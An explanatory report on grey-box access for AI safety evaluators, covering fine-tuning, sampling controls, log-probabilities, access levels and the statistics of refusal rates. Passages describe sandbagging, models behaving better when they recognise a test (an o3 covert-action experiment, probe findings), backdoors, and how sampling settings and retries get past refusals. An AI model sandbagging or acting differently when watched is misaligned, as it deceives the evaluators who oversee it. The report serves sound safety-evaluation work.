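# Grey-box access for AI safety evaluators: fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities

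## What grey-box access lets an evaluator see and change

Grey-box access to an AI model is more than being able to send it prompts and read its replies, but less than full access to its internal workings. AI developers can grant it to outside evaluators, the institutes, companies and academics who test models for weak safeguards or for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Grey-box access adds three main tools to prompting. Evaluators can train a copy of the model further on data they choose, control how the software draws each word of a reply, and see the probability the model gave to each word.

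### From prompt to text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

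To produce a reply, the software first assembles the prompt, usually with a system prompt in front of it (standing instructions that the user does not see), and cuts the whole into tokens. The network turns this sequence into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

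Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a number the developer or user sets. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

Suppose a user asks for something the model may refuse, and the model's vocabulary has only three tokens: "I", "Sure" and "Here". A refusal such as "I can't help with that" would start with "I", while an answer would start with "Sure" or "Here".

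| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Log-probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 | −0.170 |
| "Sure" | 2 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 | −2.170 |
| "Here" | 1 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 | −3.170 |

At a temperature of 1, about 16% of replies open with something other than a refusal, compared with 37% at 2 and 2% at 0.5. The network is identical in all three cases, so the refusal rate depends on the temperature as well as the model. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. At very high temperatures, all tokens become about equally likely.

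Temperature is one of several sampling controls. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to produce strange sentences. To reduce this, a top-k cut-off keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a top-p cut-off keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. But these cut-offs can also remove the unlikely reply an evaluator is looking for. In the example, a top-k of 1 would make the model appear to always refuse. A random seed, where the service offers one, fixes the random draws so that someone else can repeat the run.

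The last column of the table holds log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit to get them (4.170 here), so the gaps between tokens survive: "I" leads "Sure" by 2 in both columns. Their main use is that they add up. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. If "Sure" is followed by a comma with probability 0.5, the two-token opening has a log-probability of −2.170 − 0.693 = −2.863, or a probability of about 5.7%. Multiplying would give the same answer, but over a whole reply the products become unmanageable. Two hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a joint probability with sixty zeros after the decimal point, and a log-probability of about −139.

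An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With log-probabilities, one query can be enough to get the probability that a response opens a given way. Services differ in how much they show. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, list three arrangements: scores for tokens the researcher names in advance, for the tokens the model actually produced, or for the few most likely tokens at each position. The third can leave out a token the evaluator is interested in if that token is unlikely and falls just below the cutoff. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, describes a similar problem, in which lists of only five tokens may have little or no overlap between the two models.

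### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine which logits come out for a given text, while sampling controls and log-probabilities leave the network unchanged. Fine-tuning also differs from prompting because changes to the weights persist. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, examples in a prompt can help a model with a new task, but what it learns from them is lost when the conversation ends.

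Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason. An evaluator who fine-tunes the finished model adds another round of training, in one of two main ways.

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a worked correct answer. The model learns to produce the answer, with the prompt serving only as context. At each position in the answer, training measures the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the demonstration's token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If a demonstration opens with "Sure" in the example above, the loss on that token starts at 2.17. Raising the token's probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11, leaving 0.1 to be split between "I" and "Here".

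In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers use this method partly because there is often no single correct reply to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives safety, politeness and tone as examples. An evaluator needs a person or another model that can write good answers to use supervised fine-tuning, but only a way to grade answers to use reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning achieves little if the model never produces a good reply.

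Bucknall and Trager add another kind of fine-tuning, in which the researcher supplies a custom loss function (the formula for the error) as well as the data. The researcher can then penalise or reward behaviour that a standard loss ignores. Bucknall and Trager also include freezing parts of the network during training in this category. This gives the researcher much more control over what happens inside the model, which bears on what counts as grey-box access, as discussed below.

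### Safeguards and the evaluator's two questions

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Refusal training builds one into the weights with the same methods as other fine-tuning. It uses demonstrations of refusing harmful requests, and preference pairs in which a refusal is chosen over a helpful answer. This training shifts probabilities, and the model may still have the knowledge needed for the harmful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that in open models of that period the shift was concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Newer methods can also affect later tokens. In tests on three models, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between positions 20 and 100.

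A classifier is a separate model that scores prompts or replies and blocks those it judges harmful. What the user then sees depends on the product. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a design in which a biology query that triggers the safeguard makes the system switch from Fable 5 to a less capable model. An update in August 2026, meant mainly to spare users with harmless questions, cut these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Evaluators who don't know that a switch took place will attribute the less capable model's answers to the model they are testing.

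Developers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt. Anthropic found that this improved the handling of harmful requests when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in its consumer app. Another option is to restrict who gets the model. According to their joint system card, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one underlying model in two configurations. Anthropic put Fable on general release with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners.

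Because safeguards sit between the weights and the user, an evaluator needs to find out both what the model could do for someone without them and whether they hold against a person trying to get past them. A refusal gives some evidence about the safeguards but almost none about the model's capabilities, because a model that cannot do a task may return the same text as one that declines to do it.

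Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 measured the model's abilities separately from its refusals. To test whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign, Anthropic used a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. That version remained well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown whether it had the ability to do them.

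Grey-box access can help an evaluator study both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting misses. It can also show whether refusal training survives further training, which matters most where ordinary customers can fine-tune the model too. Log-probabilities can show that a model came close to complying with a request it refused. An evaluator needs to decide which question each test is for, because a fine-tuned copy that gives a good estimate of ability may be weak evidence of how the product on sale behaves.

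### Three depths of access

The case for partial access grew out of Shevlane's (2022) argument in *Structured Access* that developers had a better option than either publishing a model or withholding it. A developer can keep the model file on its own servers, where users can't copy it, and let people use the model remotely. Structured access combines use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, with modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. A cloud service could still let users make authorised changes without giving them the file. Fine-tuning through an interface is one such change.

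Shevlane's main concern was preventing misuse. A year later, Bucknall and Trager asked how much access safety researchers need. They coded 66 safety papers by the access each had used, interviewed 12 researchers, and sorted the types of access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and "meta" access, such as to training data and earlier versions. Simple sampling was enough for many evaluations of 2023 models, though the interviewees expected that to change. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build special research interfaces offering, among other things, logits, a choice of sampling algorithms and at least supervised fine-tuning. These are the three grey-box tools, though the report did not group them under that name.

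The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. It defines black-box access as designing inputs and analysing outputs. White-box access gives an evaluator the full system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its logits) and its gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the loss), along with the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and code. It argues that black-box access is not enough because a finite set of prompts can prove that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that none does.

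Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, kept the colours and filled in the contents:

- Black-box access covers prompting before release, and also helpful-only versions, the model's written-out reasoning, and the ability to switch classifiers off.
- Grey-box access adds unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and logits, a view of some internal activations, and the responses of the classifiers.
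- White-box access adds the power to view and change the model's internal states in full, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and direct access to the classifiers.

Testing a helpful-only model reveals a great deal about dangerous abilities, but it counts as black-box access because the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads replies. The labels describe how much of a model an evaluator can see and change, and are a poor guide to how much a test will reveal.

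Fine-tuning is where the schemes part ways:

| Source | Log-probabilities | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Fine-tuning with a custom loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Sampling | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box | White-box | White-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box | Grey-box | White-box |

Even Charnock and colleagues are not fully consistent, since their opening definition, taken from the 2024 paper, still lists fine-tuning under white-box access. Fine-tuning operates on weights and gradients, which is a reason to count it as white-box, but an evaluator who uploads a dataset and gets back a model to query never sees them. Casper and colleagues narrow the disagreement with a term for such cases, "de facto white-box" access, in which people run processes on a model indirectly and cannot copy its weights. They describe it as a very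 light shade of grey, and give fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface as an example of indirect access to a model's parameters.

From here on, "grey-box access" means the access on Charnock and colleagues' list, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning (without the content filters that developers apply to ordinary customers' training data) but not custom-loss fine-tuning. Readers of other evaluations should check what the term covers, because definitions differ. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it by reasoning text, logits and samples of internal logs, and does not mention fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses it for a company that has the logs and system prompts of a model it deploys but cannot see the model's internals. A claim of "grey-box testing" could be true in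 that last sense even if nobody had seen the model's log-probabilities.

How much each of the three depths of access helps depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see, from outputs alone to logits or log-probabilities and then to the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and size mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, and deeper layers added little. When the kinds of lie were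 absent from the auditor's training, more access did not always help. None of the three tasks tests for dangerous capabilities, and the study leaves the value of fine-tuning open because the auditors could only look at the models. Still, the results are a good reason to ask what each form of access would add to a particular test.

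## Deciding what access to ask for

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim the evaluation tests. Bucknall and Trager call the target "minimally sufficient access", the least that lets researchers do their work. Broader access takes longer to negotiate and adds security risks, and a developer has good reason to refuse any item whose purpose the evaluator can't explain.

### Working back from the claim

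The first step is to state the claim precisely enough that a result could refute it. "The model is safe" is too vague. A usable claim specifies the model version, the safeguards around it, the type of user, and the score or rate that would count against the claim.

Next, the evaluator imagines a clean result and lists explanations for it other than a lack of ability. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a test of hacking skills, it may lack the skills, but it may also have refused, a classifier may have blocked its replies, the prompts may have been poor, or the model may have been sandbagging (performing below its real ability). Each item on the request should help rule out at least one of these other explanations. A helpful-only version addresses refusals, turning off the classifiers prevents blocking, and fine-tuning on demonstrations can help with poor prompting and sandbagging. If an explanation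 would not change the conclusion, the evaluator doesn't need to request access to rule it out.

| Claim | Least access that can test it | Why ordinary prompts fall short |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do X" | Prompts | They don't, since one verified success is enough |
| "The model cannot do X" | A helpful-only version and unfiltered fine-tuning | Failure may come from refusal, weak prompting or sandbagging |
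| "It does Y less than once in 10,000 replies" | Known sampling settings, with either about 30,000 replies or log-probabilities | A few hundred clean replies are compatible with a rate near 1% |
| "It stays safe if customers fine-tune it" | The fine-tuning service that customers will use, filters included | Prompts test only the weights as they are now |
| "The classifiers stop harmful requests" | Classifier responses and a way to switch the classifiers off | The reply may not show which safeguard blocked the request |
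| "The developer's published score is right" | The same model version, system prompt and sampling settings | Different settings can produce a different score |
| "It behaves the same when nobody is testing it" | Its written reasoning, plus activations the evaluator can view and change | A model may recognise a test without writing that it does |

If the true rate of Y were exactly one in 10,000, then 10,000 replies would contain no case of it about 37% of the time. The figure of 30,000 is roughly the number of replies needed to bring that chance below 5%. An evaluator with a large budget could do this with prompts alone, but a claim that the rate is below one in a million would need about three million replies with no case of Y. In 2023, a PhD student told Bucknall and Trager that getting statistically significant results through a commercial interface could be expensive. Log-probabilities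 can reduce the number of replies needed, at least where the evaluator can specify the text that counts as Y.

To test the claim about customers, the evaluator should first fine-tune the model the way customers do, with the developer's filters applied to the training data. A second run without the filters would not test the claim by itself, but comparing the two runs shows how much of the protection came from the filters.

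The request should also cover information about the model. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees said that developers' interfaces lacked crucial facts about the models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training with human feedback, then learned that the model had not been trained that way. An evaluator should at least ask which version it is testing, how the developer trained it, and whether that version will stay available long enough for someone to repeat the work.

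### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned their list of black-, grey- and white-box tools into three access levels for dangerous capability evaluations. Each level also covers what the developer tells evaluators and how much time they get, and each includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including a helpful-only version and written reasoning | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, custom-loss fine-tuning and direct access to classifiers |
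| Information | System prompt, the model's tools, topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform | Adds sampling settings in the product and detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

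The levels are useful shorthand, but a contract should still name each tool. For example, Charnock and colleagues count logits and a view of some activations as grey-box access but leave both off their list for AL2, so a developer could truthfully claim to have granted AL2 without providing either.

Developers can also combine different levels of access, and Charnock and colleagues discuss which trade-offs make sense. If a developer can give the evaluator only a few days, log-probabilities partly make up for the lack of time by reducing the number of samples needed. Providing many internal reports helps much less, because the evaluator won't have time to use them. Other gaps can't be filled this way. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

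### What the EU Code requires

Charnock and colleagues also use the three levels to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models, and the Code is a voluntary way to meet them. Its rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

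Charnock and colleagues say the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for "appropriate" access. They match AL1 to what the Code terms "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, and treat AL1 as the minimum. All three phrases come from the Code's glossary, which defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, by any of the three routes. Access should therefore be judged by whether it achieves that purpose, since the glossary does not set up three grades for a company to choose from. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

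Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams must have "adequate" access to carry out the tests the Code prescribes. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. The Code lists logits and gradients together, although Charnock and colleagues put gradients at AL3. Appendix 3.5 extends the duty to outside evaluators.

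Whether access is adequate depends on the tests, and the required tests seem to need more than AL1. Under Appendix 3.2, elicitation must be at least state of the art (fine-tuning is one example) and must at least match what misusers in the risk scenario could do. Under Appendix 3.3, tests of safeguards must include adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Evaluators at AL1 cannot fine-tune the model, so AL1 looks too low to be the minimum where the scenario includes someone who can. A company could answer that fine-tuning is only an example and that the Code lets it weigh the security risks of deeper access. But an evaluator asking for fine-tuning has a good case in the text, because one of the Code's opening recitals states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk.

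The 20 business days are also more flexible than they may appear. Charnock and colleagues call them a "minimal requirement", but under Appendix 3.4, evaluators must have enough time for the particular risk and method, and "at least 20 business days" is an example of what suits most risks and methods. A shorter window is not automatically a breach, though the developer would need to explain why it was enough. A new method might need longer.

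Evaluators may want their own agreements to include another of the Code's rules, which bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. This helps keep the test questions private and makes it harder for a developer to train on them.

The Code has also become a reference point for comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the practice of eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, with the Code's two appendices on evaluators. Some of the Code's terms are still unsettled. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators need to be.

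The AI Act's provisions on the Commission's own access mention interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would specify that this includes model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's own employees have. That would go well beyond AL2, but an institute or company testing a model could not invoke the regulator's powers for itself.

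### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written down their terms. The launch notice for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 therefore also starts from the claim being evaluated, and it leaves the parties to work out what access is sufficient.

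AEF-1 is more definite about fine-tuning, which it says developers should provide to evaluators where users can fine-tune the model. A developer can't credibly call fine-tuning too dangerous for a vetted evaluator while selling it to customers. But the rule doesn't cover models that customers can't fine-tune. An evaluator may still need to fine-tune such a model to find out what it is capable of, perhaps because the scenario is that someone steals the weights. The evaluator would have to base that request on the general clause about sufficient access.

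SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published how it applies the standard. Before a release, it asks for a model snapshot as close as possible to the product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, to see what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. SecureBio does not mention fine-tuning the model itself in its published practices.

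SecureBio's disclosure rule is easy to follow and would improve most evaluation reports. SecureBio lists the configurations it had for each test and how long it had them, and says so publicly if it thinks the access was insufficient. Readers can then tell whether a model passed a hard test or just the only one the evaluators had time to run.

### What evaluators get

In 2025, evaluators got far less time than in the Code's example. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had a week. Even AL1, the lowest level, includes 20 business days, so these evaluations fell short of it on time alone. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but rarely have time to design new methods or rerun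 tests that failed.

Access to the models was also uneven. Some evaluators could read a model's written reasoning, and government institutes received several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers to test safeguards. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, obtained a statement from OpenAI that its findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement takes the developer little effort, and the evaluator learns from it whether its tests missed something large, although METR had to trust that OpenAI's statement was accurate. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public reports, so private arrangements may have gone further.

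### What commercial interfaces offer

An evaluator without a special agreement gets the same interface as customers. Charnock and colleagues class this as no access before deployment. They note that the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that rate limits can keep the sample too small for firm conclusions. Even so, customers have had each of the three grey-box tools in some form.

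| Tool | Documented examples | What to check for the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's service in 2023; GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure, cited in January 2026 | Whether this version allows it, by which training method, and what data the filters reject |
| Sampling controls | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as catalogued in 2023 | Which settings can be changed, over what range, and whether there is a random seed |
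| Log-probabilities | OpenAI in 2023 | How many tokens are shown at each position, and whether written reasoning is covered |

These examples, all from Charnock and colleagues, are evidence that developers can build such tools and run them at scale, but only weak evidence of what any model on sale in December 2026 offers. Charnock and colleagues cited GPT-4o, for instance, the year after OpenAI released GPT-5. A company may offer a tool on one model but not the next, so the evaluator has to check the documentation for the exact version and keep a dated copy with the results.

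It is also worth testing whether a setting works. An evaluator can send the same open-ended prompt 20 times at a low temperature and 20 times at a high one. If the replies vary just as much in both batches, the setting may have no effect, and a report that gives the temperature as 0 would be misleading.

### How much access is enough

People who have studied evaluator access disagree about how much is enough, partly because they have different tests and different years in mind.

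The case for using prompts alone comes mainly from 2023. Most of the evaluation work that Bucknall and Trager reviewed studied behaviour, and an interviewee saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in comparing inputs with outputs. Of the 15 evaluation papers in their sample, five reached the models only through an outside interface. Even then, Bucknall and Trager added that sampling was preferable after dedicated fine-tuning. Only one part of the case still holds, the first row of the table of claims, which is that prompts are enough to prove that a model can do something. If prompts have already proved a dangerous ability, an evaluator gains little by negotiating for weeks to prove it again.

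Developers tend to argue that access should depend on the case. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose" and carried out "where appropriate". This is reasonable, but the developer usually decides what is appropriate, and may have a release date to meet.

Charnock and colleagues say AL2 is "clearly within reach" of the leading companies. They argue that companies have provided its main tools before, that the security risks are unlikely to be significant, and that remote interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices borrowed from other industries can manage the remaining risks. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because their precedents for fine-tuning and log-probabilities are OpenAI's 2023 guides for ordinary users, and a service with content filters is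 no precedent for unfiltered fine-tuning of an unreleased model. They also concede that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design and that leaked fine-tuning data could help misusers. Security specialists have begun to work on secure access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), for example, draws on 39 experts. The case for AL2 is still fairly strong, because the tools exist and the remaining obstacles are mostly staff time and willingness.

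*Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls for controlled but substantial access to model internals. The most detailed argument for deeper access is in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI and limited to the risk of losing control of AI systems. It starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. If a model can do this and can also deceive, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of good behaviour in real use.

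Apollo Research's evidence includes an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So believing it was being tested made the model behave better. But editing the model's written reasoning doesn't require access to activations or gradients, though it does require more than ordinary prompting.

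The argument for requesting access to activations is that a model may be aware it is being evaluated without writing so. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations. The probes found signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Reading the replies would not have revealed the unwritten cases, though the 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of the probes. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control wherever the developer has built one for itself.

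The two camps are closer than their labels make them seem. Apollo Research's minimum is written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's tools and intermediate activations. Charnock and colleagues classify most of this, including viewing some activations, as black- or grey-box access. The main addition is the ability to change what happens inside the model. Apollo Research would itself receive the access it is asking for, so its argument needs close examination, but its examples do show tests that evaluators cannot run with AL2 access.

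For a claim that a model lacks some dangerous skill, AL2 is a sensible request, and evaluation awareness matters mainly if it leads the model to underperform. For a claim about how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, the evaluator should also ask for activations and a way to alter them. Outsiders often don't know what tools a developer has built, which makes it hard to ask for the right one. Apollo Research's proposal of access parity would avoid this problem by giving outside evaluators the equivalent of any access the developer's own evaluation relied on, unless the developer could show that it was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well.

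## Choosing sampling settings and the number of attempts

A safety test can use the settings that users get, or it can cover the range of settings that someone could choose. Testing at the product's settings estimates how often ordinary users will get a harmful reply from this version of the model, and the estimate no longer applies if the developer changes a setting. Testing across the range is meant to find the highest rate of harmful replies that a person who controls the settings could get. If a model fails only at a temperature of 2 and the product runs at 1, the failure matters because anyone who downloads or steals the weights could raise the temperature, but it is weak evidence about the product.

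The range of sampling settings an evaluator can test depends on the model. People who run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can choose any temperature and cut-off. Customers of the leading closed models have lost most of the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, temperature, top-p and log-probabilities work only with reasoning switched off, which isn't possible on GPT-6 Astra. It is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, but the evaluator is then testing the model without reasoning. To test these models at several temperatures in their normal configuration, an evaluator needs the developer to restore the controls. The evaluator should also ask which temperature the product uses.

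Even where the temperature is fixed, customers can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, and can try again after a refusal. A developer can limit the number of attempts with rate caps and bans but can't prevent retries altogether, so a test of the range of outputs customers can reach should include repeated attempts.

Tests of ability need separately chosen settings, because the temperature that produces the most compliance may not produce the best work. The evaluator can try several settings on practice tasks, keep the best one, and run the real test once. Trying ten settings on the real test and reporting the highest score would overstate the model's ability.

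### How temperature changes a refusal rate

Suppose that after a harmful request a model has only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal, with a logit of 5, and one that starts a compliant answer, with a logit of 0. The softmax formula then gives a compliance probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5/T}}$$

| Temperature | Compliance per attempt | At least once in 10 attempts | At least once in 100 attempts |
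|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 55% | 99.96% |

Between temperatures of 0.5 and 2, the compliance rate rises about 1,700-fold. An evaluator who tested at 0.5 to get tidy results would probably never see a failure that a user at 2 would meet about once in 13 tries. (Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise for the same reason, since it changes the quantity the evaluator is trying to measure.)

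A cut-off can hide the failure completely. With top-p at 0.9, applied after the temperature, only the refusal token can be sampled, because it has more than 92% of the probability at all three temperatures. Raising top-p to 0.95 allows the compliant token to be sampled at a temperature of 2 but not at 1. A report that gives the temperature without the cut-offs therefore omits settings that helped determine the result.

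Real models are more complicated than the example. A reply that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer begins, and the temperature affects how every one of them is sampled. High temperatures also produce nonsense, which some scoring methods count as compliance because it contains no refusal.

### Repeated attempts

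The last two columns of the table come from a short calculation. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Attempts are close to independent only when they are made in separate conversations, because within one conversation each reply becomes part of the next prompt. A user who rewords the request after every refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A developer who bans accounts after a few flagged requests keeps $k$ small. The evaluator should choose $k$ to fit the scenario, for example 10 for a casual user and 1,000 or more for someone with a script.

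The person making the attempts also has to recognise a success. That is easy if success means the model stops refusing. But if the request is for a difficult technical answer, one correct reply among 100 helps only someone who can tell it from the 99 wrong ones. When evaluators test ability, they should therefore report the single-attempt rate next to the rate for $k$ attempts.

### What a clean run proves

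If an evaluator sees no failures in $n$ tries, the failure rate could still be above zero. The usual way to bound it is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean run became implausible. With a true rate of $p$, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

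By the rule of three, if there are no failures in 300 tries, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would produce no failures in 300 tries less than 5% of the time. The same rule gives the figure of 30,000 replies for a one-in-10,000 claim. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Getting 300 clean replies can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would give a moderately persistent user who makes 100 attempts a 63% chance of success. To support the claim that a user with $k$ attempts has less than a 5% chance, the evaluator needs about 58 clean replies for every attempt, or roughly 5,800 for $k = 100$. If failures are too rare to appear in any feasible number of replies, the evaluator has to estimate the rate indirectly.

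The bound also applies only to what the evaluator sampled. Sending one request 300 times bounds the failure rate for that request, while sending 300 different requests once each bounds only the average rate over requests of that kind, a few of which could still fail often.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show how much this variation matters. They treat each request as having its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large $N$, the share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ attempts is then approximately

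$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. A single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. If every request had that same rate, 100 attempts would break practically all of them. With the rates spread out as the curve describes, 100 attempts break about 74% and 1,000 break about 89%, because some requests hardly ever succeed.

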